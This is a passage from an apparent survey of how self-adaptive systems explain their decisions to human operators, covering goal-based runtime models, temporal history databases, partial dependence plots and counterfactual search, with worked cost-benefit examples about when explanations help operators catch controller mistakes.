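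That last result makes sense as arithmetic but would be a poor outcome in a real attack, because the automatic change could be the wrong response and the operator who might have noticed has been left out.

### Explaining ahead of time

One way to avoid this is to use the quiet minutes before the overload. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to preparatory notifications, which tell operators about a task before they have to do it. People who are interrupted without warning may not understand the context of the new task, and a notification can help them focus on it beforehand. Li and colleagues again treat the notification as a tactic, and their method works out when to send it and in what form, allowing for the operator's training and the chance that the operator ignores it. Their example is people and robots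 delivering goods together.

In the website example, the controller could notify the new operator as soon as traffic starts to climb. Suppose the interruption subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome, the operator reads 60% of such notices, and the controller can detect whether they opened this one. If the overload comes and the operator is prepared, connecting the machine by hand is worth 0.8 × 50, or 40, which is 10 more than the automatic change. The notice is worth sending if the chance of an overload is more than one in six.

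If the operator reads only 20% of notices, a notice is worth sending only when the chance of overload is at least one in two. False alarms probably teach people to ignore notices. A model that assumed a fixed reading rate would keep recommending notices at a one in six chance of overload, even as the operator read fewer of them and the true threshold rose towards one in two.

Explanations can come even earlier. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) deals with a person who can take over from an automated agent (the "terminator" of the title). In the first phase, the system collects many recordings of the agent's behaviour and shows the person a small selection. In the second, the agent works and the person decides when to step in. The system should select the recordings that make the person's later interventions as beneficial as possible, and these may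 not be the most typical ones.

For SWIM, a new operator could spend half an hour watching ten recorded traffic spikes, including some in which the forecast was badly wrong. This would take none of the operator's time during the next spike. The operator would learn, for instance, that the predictor tends to miss rapid rises. The training would not replace an explanation of the current decision, however, because the operator cannot learn from recordings which forecast the controller is using now.

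All this suggests that the worked example leaves out a benefit. It treats each explanation as though the operator forgot it immediately. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models people who learn over repeated decisions. A person starts with a belief h₀ about how much some factor matters, and the true value is a. In the paper's simplest example, after the factor has come up m times the belief is:

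h = wᵐ · h₀ + (1 − wᵐ) · a

The parameter w, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the person learns. After three rounds, an eighth of the original error remains if w = 0.5, and nearly three quarters remains if w = 0.9. The paper finds that showing people informative factors is worthwhile if future outcomes are given enough weight, and that they need more weight when the person learns slowly.

Operator learning could reverse the result for the controller that is wrong only 2% of the time. Explaining one of its decisions causes an immediate loss of 0.79. But if the explanation permanently raised the operator's unaided catch rate by one percentage point, it would save 0.02 on every later decision and make up the loss after about 40 decisions. A controller that acts every minute would get there in about 40 minutes. The loss would not be made up if the operator changed jobs before then, or if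 the controller learned and its behavior changed too soon for the operator's knowledge to be of enough use.

### Fitting the explanation to the person

The catch rates of 0.3 and 0.7 are for a hypothetical average operator. *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems* points out that training, attention and ability vary between people and over time in the same person, and argues that the decision to involve operators should itself be adaptive.

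*A Probabilistic Model for Personality Trait Focused Explainability* (Alharbi, Huang and Garlan, 2021) adds personality to the model, using a person's traits to decide how much explanation to give. The paper demonstrates this with Grid, a virtual game that a person and a system play together. To use it on a night shift, a company would have to give its operators a personality test and show that the results predict how they respond to explanations. An operator's record of good and bad overrides is probably a better guide, and operators would have less reason to object to it.

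Attention is harder to record, because it can lapse within minutes and no sensor measures it directly. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis et al., 2026) uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner can't observe the true state directly and has to choose based on what it can observe. The paper's system, COMPASS, treats the user's attention and understanding as hidden and uses feedback to estimate them.

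An example, again with invented numbers, shows the reasoning. A controller estimates a probability of 0.8 that the operator is attentive. Attentive operators acknowledge an alert within ten seconds 90% of the time, and inattentive ones do so 20% of the time. If ten seconds pass with no response, the probability that the operator is attentive falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.16), or one third. The controller might then send one short line instead of a paragraph, or stop relying on the operator to catch anything.

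COMPASS writes its explanations with large language models, adjusting the tone, level of detail and structure of its prompts. One of its two test cases is a building site where three robots and one worker share jobs such as plumbing and painting, and the plan must have at least a 95% chance of success. A robotics expert, a finance administrator and a member of the public would each get a different account of the same plan. User feedback is optional because Vázquez and colleagues expect many people to skip it, as callers skip the survey after a helpline call.

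COMPASS starts only when a user asks for an explanation, so it doesn't decide when to explain and would not help an operator who has no idea that anything is wrong. It aims to maximise both how far users accept its explanations and how effective the explanations are. An operator can accept an explanation as clear and still reject the plan, so maximising acceptance isn't quite the same as rewarding blind agreement. But the planner will learn to produce pleasant prose if that is mostly what users' feedback rewards. Vázquez and colleagues ran a study with 32 participants, which they present as an initial look at how people perceive different versions and as the basis for a longer study.

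Peña-Cáceres and colleagues use data to learn when a smart home should explain itself. Developers list the points at which the home could give an explanation, such as when the heating switches off. While the home is running, a machine learning model uses the situation, the user's profile and their past behaviour to predict when the user needs an explanation and what type, so the approach doesn't assume a single, fixed kind of operator. In a companion paper, Peña-Cáceres and colleagues (2025) use language models to write the explanations.

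In their experiment, the explanations were modestly more understandable, unobtrusive and adaptable. In the worked example, less obtrusive explanations lower D, the penalty for delay. More understandable ones might raise c₁, the catch rate, but none of the three measures shows whether people noticed more of the home's mistakes. A model that learns when people want an explanation can also miss times when they need one, because a person who has wrongly accepted a decision has no reason to ask.

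### Where the numbers come from

The frameworks of Li and colleagues are best read as methods for working out the consequences of assumptions about operators. The news website example illustrates the method rather than testing it. The paper on supervising operators, listed in the conference programme as *Explanation for Human-on-the-loop*, had a five-minute slot among the new ideas. Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022) extended that framework in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* and evaluated it on a realistic industrial control system. Using a realistic system makes the machine half of the model more credible, but it doesn't show how often a tired operator would catch a bad decision.

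How much this matters depends on how much a wrong assumption changes the answer. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time in the worked example.

| Change to the example | Error rate above which explaining pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.9% |
| Explanation raises the catch rate to 0.5, not 0.7 | 7.8% |
| Explanation raises wrongful overrides to 0.10, not 0.05 | 6.3% |
| Explanation lowers wrongful overrides to 0.01 | 2.0% |
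| Delay costs 5, not 1 | 13.8% |
| A wrong decision costs 20, not 100 | 18.6% |

The advice is the same in every row for a controller that is wrong a third of the time, but it reverses in four of the five altered rows for one that is wrong 5% of the time. The model is therefore least dependable for fairly good controllers, which are presumably the ones companies deploy.

The fourth row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the example assumed that explanations make operators interfere more, when a clear explanation of a sound decision could just as well reassure them. A model checker can't settle which of these happens, because that depends on how people react.

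In a user study that Garlan reports, explanations multiplied people's odds of correctly judging a robot's route by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). If the same ratio applied to an operator who catches 30% of wrong decisions, the catch rate would rise to 62%, with an interval from 47% to 75%. The break-even error rate could then be anywhere from 3.5% to 9.3%. That range reflects only sampling error. A bigger worry is that judging a route on a map may have little in common with judging a traffic forecast during an outage.

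A team could get better numbers by running the two-group test proposed earlier for SWIM with its own operators, which would yield all four operator rates. The rates would probably still be too optimistic. Half the decisions in the test are unsound, so operators look hard for mistakes. They may look less hard on a shift where 49 out of 50 decisions are sound.

### How a system could know that its decision is doubtful

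Even if we knew everything about the operator, we would still not know p, the chance that this decision is wrong. Most of the approach's value depends on p.

If a controller is wrong 4% of the time, which is almost exactly the break-even point, explaining all of its next 1,000 decisions would gain only about 24 in total. Suppose the controller can divide those decisions into 900 routine ones, of which 1% are wrong, and 100 doubtful ones, of which 31% are wrong. Explaining only the doubtful ones would gain about 1,100, compared with about 2 for explaining 100 decisions picked at random.

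A narrow margin between the best option and the next is an obvious sign of doubt, and it matters when a plausible mistake in the inputs would mean that the chosen option leads to a large loss. In the first SWIM example, lowering the dimmer scored 0.73 and adding a server scored 0.70. If those scores are accurate, choosing the wrong option loses only 0.03, so an operator could do little to improve the outcome.

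So a better test is to change the inputs and plan again. The controller could run its planner on ten plausible versions of the traffic forecast. If the spike ends quickly in eight of them and lasts an hour in two, and the planner would add a server in those two, the decision has roughly a 20% chance of being wrong. That is five times the break-even rate. The result also gives the operator something definite to check, namely whether there is any reason to expect a long spike. (A simpler alternative is to filter by fixed thresholds, as Metzger and colleagues do on their dashboard.)

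Limiting explanations to decisions that the controller rates as uncertain works only for the kinds of uncertainty that the predictor models. If a television advertisement is about to run and the controller has no data about it, all ten forecasts will show traffic falling, and the planner will rate its decision as safe. The operator then gets no explanation, even though catching such problems is the operator's job.

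The controller could also explain a random sample of the decisions it classifies as routine. In the example, explaining 45 of the 900 would cost about 54, a small part of the 1,100 gained. These explanations would keep operators in practice and occasionally reveal a mistake that the controller had no way to detect. Sampling would be far too slow for measuring the error rate, because if 1% of routine decisions were wrong, a sample of 45 would include a wrong one less than half the time.

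Replaying recorded traffic is faster. A team could rerun each of the day's decisions overnight in a simulator with the alternative action and count how often the alternative would have done better. After some weeks, the team would have an error rate for each type of situation, such as "rapid rise, one server spare, evening". The controller could then look up p in these records instead of relying on its own confidence. The effect of an unannounced advertisement would show up in the records, but only after the first few evenings had gone wrong.

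## Demonstrations that explain decisions from goals and recorded history

Replaying a day's traffic can show how often a controller goes wrong in a given situation. An operator who doubts a particular decision needs the reasons for it, and a system can give them only if it has stored them in a form that a program can search. Nelly Bencomo and several groups of co-authors have published demonstrations of such explanations since 2012. The early demonstrations used models that link each decision to a goal, and later ones added a searchable history.

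### From a decision to the assumption behind it

In *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems*, Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues (2012) argue that a system should explain its behaviour in terms of its requirements. Their first example is an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. It can clean at night, when electricity is cheaper, or while the flat is empty, when nobody can trip over it. The developers resolve this conflict between cost and safety with an explicit assumption, or "claim", that there is no tripping hazard. The robot cleans at night as long as the claim holds.

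No sensor measures a tripping hazard, so the developers break the claim down into conditions the robot can check, such as a constant light level and no sudden bumps. If someone switches on a light, that condition and the claim both fail, and the robot changes to cleaning when the flat is empty. Owners who are surprised by their electricity bill could then learn that the robot must avoid tripping people and that it kept finding them awake. In the example, the owners understand this but still object to the bill. The explanation is useful here because it leads people to a rule they want to change, and the developers change the software so that an interrupted robot tries again the following night.

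The network of goals and claims is a runtime model, a representation of the system's goals, state or structure that stays up to date while the system runs. Bencomo and colleagues apply the same idea to GridStix, a real flood-prediction network that had 14 sensor nodes on the River Ribble in north-west England. The nodes ran on batteries and solar panels. Wi-Fi gave the data more routes to the gateway if a node failed, but Bluetooth used less power. On the basis of laboratory tests, the designers chose Wi-Fi for floods and recorded the claim that Bluetooth would be too risky. In simplified form, the claim was:

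too risky = (river deep OR soon to be deep) AND (Bluetooth breaks up the network more than Wi-Fi OR too little data to tell)

In a simulation based on data from the river, GridStix switched to Bluetooth while the water was high. This would alarm an operator who knew the original design. The 2012 paper traces the change in four parts:

1. What: the network stayed in operation for longer.
2. How: it had replaced Wi-Fi with Bluetooth during high flow and floods.
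3. History: the system had collected enough data, and Bluetooth had broken up the network no more than Wi-Fi had.
4. Why: this disproved the claim. Without it, Bluetooth had the better overall balance of power use and resilience.

Because the assumption is explicit in the answer, an operator can check it. GridStix normally used Wi-Fi in floods, so an operator could reasonably ask whether the Bluetooth data came mostly from calm water.

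At 30% cloud cover, the network lasted about 250 hours with claim monitoring and about 180 without it. Above roughly 40%, monitoring gave no benefit. These figures are evidence that the adaptation worked, but they are not evidence about the explanation, which the researchers put together themselves to show that a system could generate it. In *Self-explanation in adaptive systems based on runtime goal-based models*, Welsh, Bencomo and colleagues (2014) went on to produce explanations from such models in a small formal language designed for the purpose.

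A trace can lead only to assumptions that someone recorded. If the developers of a SWIM controller had recorded that "evening spikes end within three minutes", the system could cite this as the reason for not adding a server, and the operator could check it against the advertising schedule. If they had built the same assumption into the forecasting code without recording it, the trace would end at the goal of keeping costs low.

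### Storing each state with its time

A goal model that holds only the current state can't show how the system reached it. In *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability*, Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues (2020) note that some systems compress their history so heavily that users can't see what a decision was based on. The researchers keep successive versions of the runtime model in a temporal graph database, which stores things as nodes and their relationships as links, and records when each node and link changed.

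The demonstration used a simulated network called Remote Data Mirroring (RDM), which protects data by copying it to distant servers. RDM can connect the servers in two ways. A minimum spanning tree uses few links, so it is cheaper and faster, while a redundant topology has spare links and is more reliable. In each time slice, RDM estimates the probability that it is meeting each goal, then picks the topology with the higher expected value, taking future time slices into account.

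Parra Ullauri's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems*, explains that the database labels each stored state with its node and time, and writes a new state only when the node changes. If a node changed at slices 1 and 10, a query for its state at slice 5 returns the version from slice 1. In a run of 2,000 slices, 112 brought no change and needed no new version. Even so, a 536-kilobyte log became a 31-megabyte database, nearly 60 times the size. The conversion took 69 seconds in total.

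The database uses the extra space to link each decision to the observation behind it, the rewards it used and the value of each option. The first entry in the thesis's sample log gives a probability of 0.5 that RDM is meeting its energy goal and 0.25 that it is meeting its reliability goal. It also lists eight rewards, one for each combination of topology and goals met or missed. The expected value is 465.1 for the spanning tree and 326.7 for the redundant topology, so RDM chooses the spanning tree. An operator can use the linked records to find out exactly why RDM did not choose the redundant topology.

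### One query, from question to answer

The researchers added time-based operations to an existing query language so that it could search the history. A query can go through all versions of a node, keep those that meet a condition ("when"), start or stop at an event ("since", "until"), or test whether something was true throughout ("always").

A later experiment provides a good case. Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, in *History-Aware Explanations* (2022), ran RDM for 1,000 slices with three targets: a probability of at least 0.8 of meeting the cost goal, 0.9 for reliability and 0.75 for performance. Suppose that at slice 646 an operator wants to know, "Since when has reliability been at risk, and what did the system try?" A query could find the answer like this:

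1. Turn "at risk" into a condition the database can test, such as a reliability estimate below 0.9.
2. Go back through the stored versions of that estimate to the start of the current bad period. This is slice 324, when the network began to lose data packets.
3. For each version since then, follow the link to the decision and read off the topology. It is the spanning tree every time.
4. Follow the link from those decisions to the priorities behind them. They are the ones the experts set at the start, and they favour the spanning tree.

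The operator could then read: "Reliability has been mostly below target since slice 324. The system has kept the spanning tree because its priorities still favour it." The system had gone 322 slices without trying anything else.

The second step is difficult because the estimates are noisy. A few fell below 0.9 before slice 324, and a few probably rose above it afterwards. A query that went back to the first low reading would start at a harmless early dip, and one that went back only to the last good reading might start at slice 640. A condition such as "at least eight of the last ten readings below 0.9" would work better, but someone has to choose it, and the starting point depends on that choice.

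Parra-Ullauri and colleagues avoided the problem by reading slice 324 off a chart. Their own query lists the latest estimates, the topology, and each goal's average over the whole run. An alarm based on that average would respond slowly. If reliability had been 0.95 for 300 slices and then dropped to 0.80, the average would take another 150 slices to fall to 0.90.

### Explaining afterwards, explaining live and letting people intervene

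The 2020 paper sets out a roadmap with four levels, each building on the one before. The group has demonstrated three of these levels on RDM.

| Level | What it adds | Demonstrated on RDM? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forensic | People can search the history after the system has stopped | Yes |
| 2. Live | People can search it while the system runs | Yes |
| 3. Externally guided | A person or another program can use the history to steer the system | Yes, with a person |
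| 4. Autonomous | The system uses its own history to make decisions | No; the thesis leaves it out |

For the live level, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues wrote a query to reassure users who see performance drop after a decision. It looks for earlier decisions that seemed bad at first but turned out well. At slice 719, for example, RDM chose the spanning tree when reliability was 0.852. Reliability fell to 0.841 in the next slice and then rose to 0.935. The query found 29 such cases in 2,000 slices.

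This explanation can mislead an operator because the query returns only the drops that recovered. The 29 recoveries don't show whether to wait out the next drop unless the operator also knows how many drops did not recover. In the 2022 run, reliability stayed mostly below target for 322 slices, and an operator who had just seen a list of recoveries might well have left the system alone. A recovery may also have nothing to do with the decision, since a noisy estimate that dips and rises again by chance would match the query too. A fairer display would give both counts, for instance "29 of the last 45 drops like this recovered within three slices" (the 45 is invented).

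Live explanation adds little computing time. The simulation took 37.5 minutes without it. Running the query after every slice raised this to 43.5 minutes when the query searched the whole history, and to 38.4 minutes when the database marked possible matches as they occurred. Marking cut the median query time from 162 milliseconds to 12. Marking works only for situations defined in advance, so an operator's unexpected question would still need the full search. But the slowest full search took about half a second, which is fast enough for an operator who has a minute to act.

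To let people steer the system, *History-Aware Explanations* adds three components to the MAPE-K loop:

- Filter takes data from the monitor, analyse and plan steps and stores the parts that developers have selected.
- Explain runs queries on the stored history and presents the results as text or charts.
- Feedback gives the user controls that act on the plan step, by changing the priorities of goals, or on the execute step, by choosing an action directly.

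In the experiment, a developer looked at the history at slice 646 and asked the system to raise the priority of reliability. The system displayed a short text about how relevant the change would be, then applied it. Average reliability rose to its target, while cost and performance got slightly worse but stayed within their targets. Later investigators can tell whether a person or the system made each decision because the database records it.

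This is a real example of a mistake that oversight should catch. RDM correctly applied priorities that no longer suited the conditions, so checking its arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

As a safeguard, the system accepts a change only if the user passes a test of opportunity, willingness and capability, the three factors that Cámara and colleagues used to model operators. Passing requires conditions such as high attention, high stamina and low stress, and the experiment assumed that the developer met them all. Few operators would have low stress during a serious outage, so a strict version of the test would lock them out when the system most needed correcting. Showing a warning and accepting the change anyway seems safer.

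The demonstration shows that a program can retrieve the relevant history while the system runs, that a person can act on it, and that the action can help. It can't show that an operator would understand the history or find the right fix, because the evaluators were members of the research team who had developed RDM. The evaluation also didn't compare the history with a simpler screen. A plain alarm for "reliability below 0.9" would also have shown that something was wrong, so the history is worth adding only if it helps more people find the outdated priorities, or find them sooner.

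Parra Ullauri counts an explanation as useful if the recipient understands the system's behaviour and feels confident interacting with it, but his thesis leaves users' understanding out of scope. He and his colleagues planned a future evaluation using the Technology Acceptance Model, which covers how useful and easy to use people find a tool and whether they intend to use it. That would measure whether operators like the explanations. The team would need a separate test of whether operators make better decisions with them.

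### Storing only some of the events

RDM makes one decision per slice. A system that learns by trial and error can produce far more data, especially during training, so Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues (2021), in *Event-driven temporal models for explanations*, filter the data before storing it. Their architecture, ETeMoX, translates the system's log into a standard format, monitors the resulting stream for patterns chosen by the developers, and saves only the matching moments to the database.

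The researchers tested ETeMoX on simulated drones that act as mobile phone masts when the ordinary network can't cope. Two drones learned where to fly to connect as many of 1,050 users as possible, over ten training episodes of 2,000 steps each. The researchers repeated the training with three reinforcement learning methods. Q-learning and SARSA keep a table with a score for each action in each state, while a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the scores with a neural network. ETeMoX worked with all three because it reads only the log.

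The table shows how much storage the Q-learning run needed and how long it took to calculate the average number of connected users in each episode. The other two methods had similar query times, and DQN needed the most storage, at 162 megabytes for the full history.

| What the database keeps | Versions | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 40,000 | 126 MB | 42.9 s |
| Every 10th step | 4,000 | 15 MB | 4.7 s |
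| Every 100th step | 400 | 1.7 MB | 0.34 s |
| Every 500th step | 80 | 0.95 MB | 0.09 s |

Averages from every 500th step differed significantly from the full-history averages for all three methods. Averages from every 10th or 100th step did not differ significantly, although a test on ten episodes could easily miss a moderate difference. Using only every 10th step, the researchers still identified the same best episode for each method.

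Sampling like this suits a developer who wants to know how training is going, but it omits nine out of ten decisions, so it doesn't suit an operator, who usually has a question about one particular decision.

Filtering by event is more promising for operators. One pattern in the drone study stores only the steps at which a drone explored, meaning it tried a lower-rated action to learn more. This happened in 1.4% of steps with Q-learning and in about 8% with the other two methods. For Q-learning, the filter cut storage to 8.8 megabytes. An operator who sees a learning controller do something odd would want to know whether it rated the action highest or was experimenting. In SWIM, an experiment during a traffic spike might justify stepping in. The filter infers whether a step was an experiment by comparing the chosen action's score with the highest one. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues point out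 that when several actions tie for the best score, it can misclassify an experiment as a deliberate choice.

Filtering the history is a riskier way to save time than the marks used for RDM, because no query can find a situation the filter has discarded, while a query about an unmarked situation is only slower. A company could reduce this risk by keeping the full history for the last hour and filtering only what is older, so that operators could ask anything about recent decisions. ETeMoX can't yet limit the history to such a time window, but its designers suggest adding this.

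Some questions take a long time to answer even when the full history is stored. The researchers wanted to know how often a user's connection passed from one drone to the other within three steps, since frequent handovers would suggest that the drones were not cooperating. The query had to check 42 million combinations of drone, user and step, which took 15 minutes for Q-learning, 19 for SARSA and over two hours for DQN. That is acceptable after a training run but too slow during an incident, so for a live system someone would have to anticipate the question and count handovers as they happened.

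### When a record becomes an explanation

Beyer and colleagues did not count plain logs as explanations in their review. Bencomo and colleagues accept that a developer could work out from the log why the vacuum cleaner acted as it did, but the entries describe code execution and take time to interpret. Linking each entry to a goal, as the later work does, solves much of that problem.

A history supplies earlier events, but a person or system still has to identify which of them were causes. This is true under both accounts of explanation used in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), a paper on how a learning system can work out which earlier events deserve credit for an outcome. The social theorist Jon Elster says that explaining something means citing an earlier event that caused it. Tim Miller, who studies explanation in AI, describes explanation as inferring a hypothesis about causes from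 observations.

How much is left to do depends on the question. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) separates four questions about an action, and a stored history copes with them unequally:

| Question | What a stored history can provide |
|---|---|
| Why did the system choose this action? | The goals, estimates and scores it used, if the log includes them |
| Why not another action? | The other action's score, if the log includes it |
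| How did the action affect the outcome? | What happened afterwards, which may have had other causes |
| What would have led to a different action? | Nothing directly; someone has to run the planner again with changed inputs |

RDM's records come close to fully explaining the choice itself. The system decided by comparing 465.1 with 326.7, so an explanation that reports those numbers has high fidelity. A neural network's stored scores are just as accurate but less informative, because the history can't show why the network scored one action higher. For the last question, the database can store simulated alternatives as branches beside the real history, but someone has to run the simulations first.

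Readers are most likely to go wrong on the question about outcomes, and the drone study contains an example. Q-learning connected the most users, and the researchers attribute this to it having fewer handovers than SARSA and DQN. But the reported handover counts are 1,784 for Q-learning, 590 for SARSA and 82,176 for DQN. SARSA had a third as many handovers as Q-learning and still connected fewer users, so fewer handovers can't explain why Q-learning beat it. The researchers had the complete history, help from the system's developers and plenty of time. An operator drawing a conclusion from the same kind of record during an outage is much less likely to notice such a mistake.

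## Computational tests of counterfactual and language-model explanations

To find out why a neural network scored one action above another, a program has to change the network's inputs and see how its output changes, because a stored history doesn't contain the reason. Researchers usually test these programs by computer too, because a simulator can supply hundreds of cases.

### Readable summaries of a black-box predictor

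Many self-adaptive systems use a neural network to predict whether they are about to miss a goal. *Efficient Self-Adaptation through Explanation-Driven White-Box Optimization* (Negri, Nicolosi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that searches for people after a fire or an earthquake. One of its requirements is to misclassify no more than 25% of obstacles. A classifier uses nine features, such as cruise speed, camera quality and smoke, to estimate the probability that the robot will meet this requirement.

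A partial dependence plot summarises the classifier as a curve. To draw one for speed, a program takes many recorded situations, sets the speed to 1 metre per second in all of them, leaves everything else unchanged and averages the predicted probabilities. It then does the same for other speeds:

PDP(x) = average over all situations i of f(x, cᵢ)

Here f is the classifier, x the speed and cᵢ the other features of situation i. The robot's curve is nearly flat up to about 4 metres per second and then drops sharply. An operator can read this to mean that the robot will probably misclassify too many obstacles above that speed.

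When Negri and colleagues drew a separate line for each situation, some lines stayed close to zero at every speed. Slowing down would barely help in those situations, but an operator who saw only the average curve might approve it.

A second kind of summary, feature importance, ranks the inputs by influence. One way to calculate it is to shuffle one input's values across the recorded situations and measure how much the classifier's error grows. The robot example used SHAP instead, and the most influential input was whether the obstacle was firm. The robot can't change that, and a ranking doesn't show which way to adjust the settings it can change.

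Explanations of this kind for adaptive robots go back to XSA (explainable self-adaptation), a framework proposed in 2022. According to Negri and colleagues, XSA explains successful adaptations and, after they occur, failed ones. Its proof of concept showed that a program could generate the explanations automatically.

### Using the explanation to plan

A system can choose its speed using a curve that shows which speeds are safe. Negri and colleagues introduced this idea, called XDA, in *Explanation-driven Self-adaptation using Model-agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) and tested it on two robotic systems. Their 2026 version, XDA-II, plans in two stages.

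In the first stage, "climbing", the planner finds the requirement most at risk and the setting with the most influence on it. It moves that setting to the value with the highest combined score, which it calculates by multiplying the curves for all the requirements. This stage alone might stop the robot, because a stationary robot doesn't endanger anyone. So in the second stage, "descending", the planner moves each setting back towards an ideal value chosen by engineers, and stops before the probability of meeting any requirement falls below a threshold, which was 0.8 in the tests.

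With invented probabilities, the choice of speed could look like this:

| Speed | Classifies obstacles well enough | Keeps its distance from people | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 m/s | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 4 m/s | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 5 m/s | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Climbing selects 0 m/s. Descending then raises the speed towards the ideal of 5 m/s and settles on 4 m/s, the highest speed in the table at which both probabilities are at least 0.8.

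Negri and colleagues tested XDA-II on six simulated systems: two versions each of a driver-assistance system, the rescue robot and a team of drones. They started each system from 200 situations that required an adaptation. XDA-II's median planning time stayed below one second on all six systems. The median reached 10 seconds with the original XDA and more than 100 seconds with two standard search methods that treat the classifier as a black box. In simulation, the adaptations XDA-II chose met the requirements about as often as those chosen by the standard methods.

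This is good evidence that the curves contain information a planner can use, but weaker evidence that they would help an operator. Negri and colleagues say that making decisions easier for people to understand was not their primary goal.

The design still has an advantage for oversight. Most explanation methods reconstruct the reason for a decision afterward. XDA-II uses the curves to make the decision, so displaying them would show part of the actual reason. The display would have to show the individual curves the planner relies on, which come from the ten recorded situations most similar to the current one, because the smoother average curve could indicate a different speed.

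Even correctly computed curves show only the classifier's predictions, which may be wrong. Negri and colleagues therefore measured success both by those predictions and by what happened in the simulator. An operator needs the simulator check because a classifier trained without data on thick smoke can produce a tidy but wrong curve. Negri and colleagues also warn that the classifier's accuracy can fall when the environment changes, in which case it would need retraining.

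Related work also uses explanations inside the control loop. *Counterfactual Self-adaptation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Camilli, 2026) uses counterfactuals to find the next adaptation. If the classifier predicts a failure, the counterfactual "the robot would have met the requirement at 3 metres per second" also identifies a change the system can make. Benecchi and colleagues (2026) use explanations to repair the classifier when conditions drift. Their system, VAI, collects extra training data on the features that matter most near the drift, which reduced the error of adaptation decisions. Such a repair could help more than any display, because it leaves the operator fewer classifier mistakes to catch.

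### How EARL searches for counterfactuals

A controller trained by reinforcement learning may have no separate prediction to plot, because its network maps states directly to actions. A counterfactual for such a controller is a state similar to the actual one in which it would have acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that finds these states by four methods.

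The test used a five-station simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. At each step, the controller chooses how many bikes to move, up to ten, and which stations to move them from and to. Its reward falls by 100 for every bike a customer wanted but couldn't get, and by 0.01 for every bike moved. The state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station.

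GANterfactual-RL is the only one of the four methods that needs training. It learns from a large set of recorded states, grouped by the action the controller took. One neural network learns to turn a state from one group into a state from another, while a second learns to tell the altered states from real ones, which pushes the first to make them realistic. The method never runs the simulator, so it gets no direct information about how one state leads to the next.

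The other three methods are versions of RACCER, which looks for states that the system could reach. It gives priority to states that are only a few actions away, that lie on a path the controller would probably take, and that the same actions would reach reliably despite chance events.

- RACCER-HTS builds a tree of possible future actions and explores the promising branches.
- RACCER-Advance also looks at future actions, but uses an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 100 candidates, keeps and varies the best, and repeats this for 24 generations.
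- RACCER-Rewind uses the same algorithm on the past. It goes back several steps and looks for earlier actions that would have led to a different decision now.

Gajcin and colleagues ran all four methods on 100 of the 306 states that came up, choosing those where the gap between the best and the worst action was large. Each method found a counterfactual for 99% of the 100 states.

| Method | Plausible | Features changed, out of 38 | Time per answer | Training |
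|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 26 | under 1 millisecond | 14 to 16 hours |
| RACCER-HTS | 100% | 12 | 191 seconds | none |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 22 | 35 seconds | none |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 23 | 71 seconds | none |

(The paper reports the share of features changed, known as sparsity, and gives two figures for the training time.)

### Answer times during an incident

An operator with a minute to act could use only two of these methods. RACCER-Advance would leave about 25 seconds to read the answer and decide. RACCER-Rewind would take 11 seconds too long, and RACCER-HTS, which changes the fewest features, would take more than three minutes. The system could start the search as soon as it made an unusual decision instead of waiting for a question, but this would help only if the operator noticed the decision some time later.

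The search could be much slower on SWIM. RACCER-Advance goes through about 2,400 candidates (24 generations of 100). SWIM simulates 18 hours of traffic in five minutes, so if each candidate needed five minutes of simulated time, a laptop running them one after another would take nearly an hour. Running them in parallel on many machines would be faster but cost more.

GANterfactual-RL generates counterfactuals instantly, but 18% of them broke basic rules, for example by showing more bikes at a station than it has room for. A program could detect and discard these, but each method produced only one counterfactual per state, so the operator would get no answer in those cases. The model would also need retraining whenever the controller's policy changed substantially, so it suits a controller that stays fixed for weeks better than one that learns every day.

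A company could use both types, with GANterfactual-RL for a quick check during the incident and RACCER-HTS for the investigation the next morning.

### What plausibility and sparsity miss

In this test, a counterfactual was plausible if it stayed within three limits based on the stations' capacity. The RACCER methods were bound to do well because they only visit states the simulator can produce. A state can stay within all three limits and still be too unusual to help an operator understand an ordinary evening.

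Sparsity matters because people can't take in many changes at once. Even the best method changed 12 features on average, which is a lot to read in a minute. The operator would also have to work out which of the 12 made the difference.

The test counted any change of action as a success, which makes the 99% coverage less impressive. The controller chooses from 250 combinations of stations and numbers of bikes, so a state in which it would have sent nine bikes instead of ten counted. The equivalent in SWIM might be "If the response time had been 910 milliseconds, the dimmer would have gone to 69% instead of 70%." That explanation could be true, plausible and as sparse as possible, but it would be useless to an operator who wants to know why there is no third server. EARL can search for a particular alternative action, but the test didn't require this, and such a search would probably take longer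 or fail more often.

RACCER varies the controller's own actions, not what an operator tends to doubt. In SWIM, it might find that "if the controller had added a server five minutes ago, it would not have lowered the dimmer now", but an operator who suspects that the forecast is wrong needs to know what the controller would do with different traffic.

A counterfactual can also score well on these measures and still be false. "If servers had been cheaper, the controller would have added one" changes a single feature, describes a possible situation and is easy to read. But it is false under the utility function of Moreno and colleagues, because saving the price of a server never justifies lowering the dimmer. A search that runs the real policy on the altered state would reveal the error, but a language model might miss it if it writes the sentence without running anything.

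Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show how useful the explanations are to users, and they propose user studies as the next step.

### Chatbots for decision data

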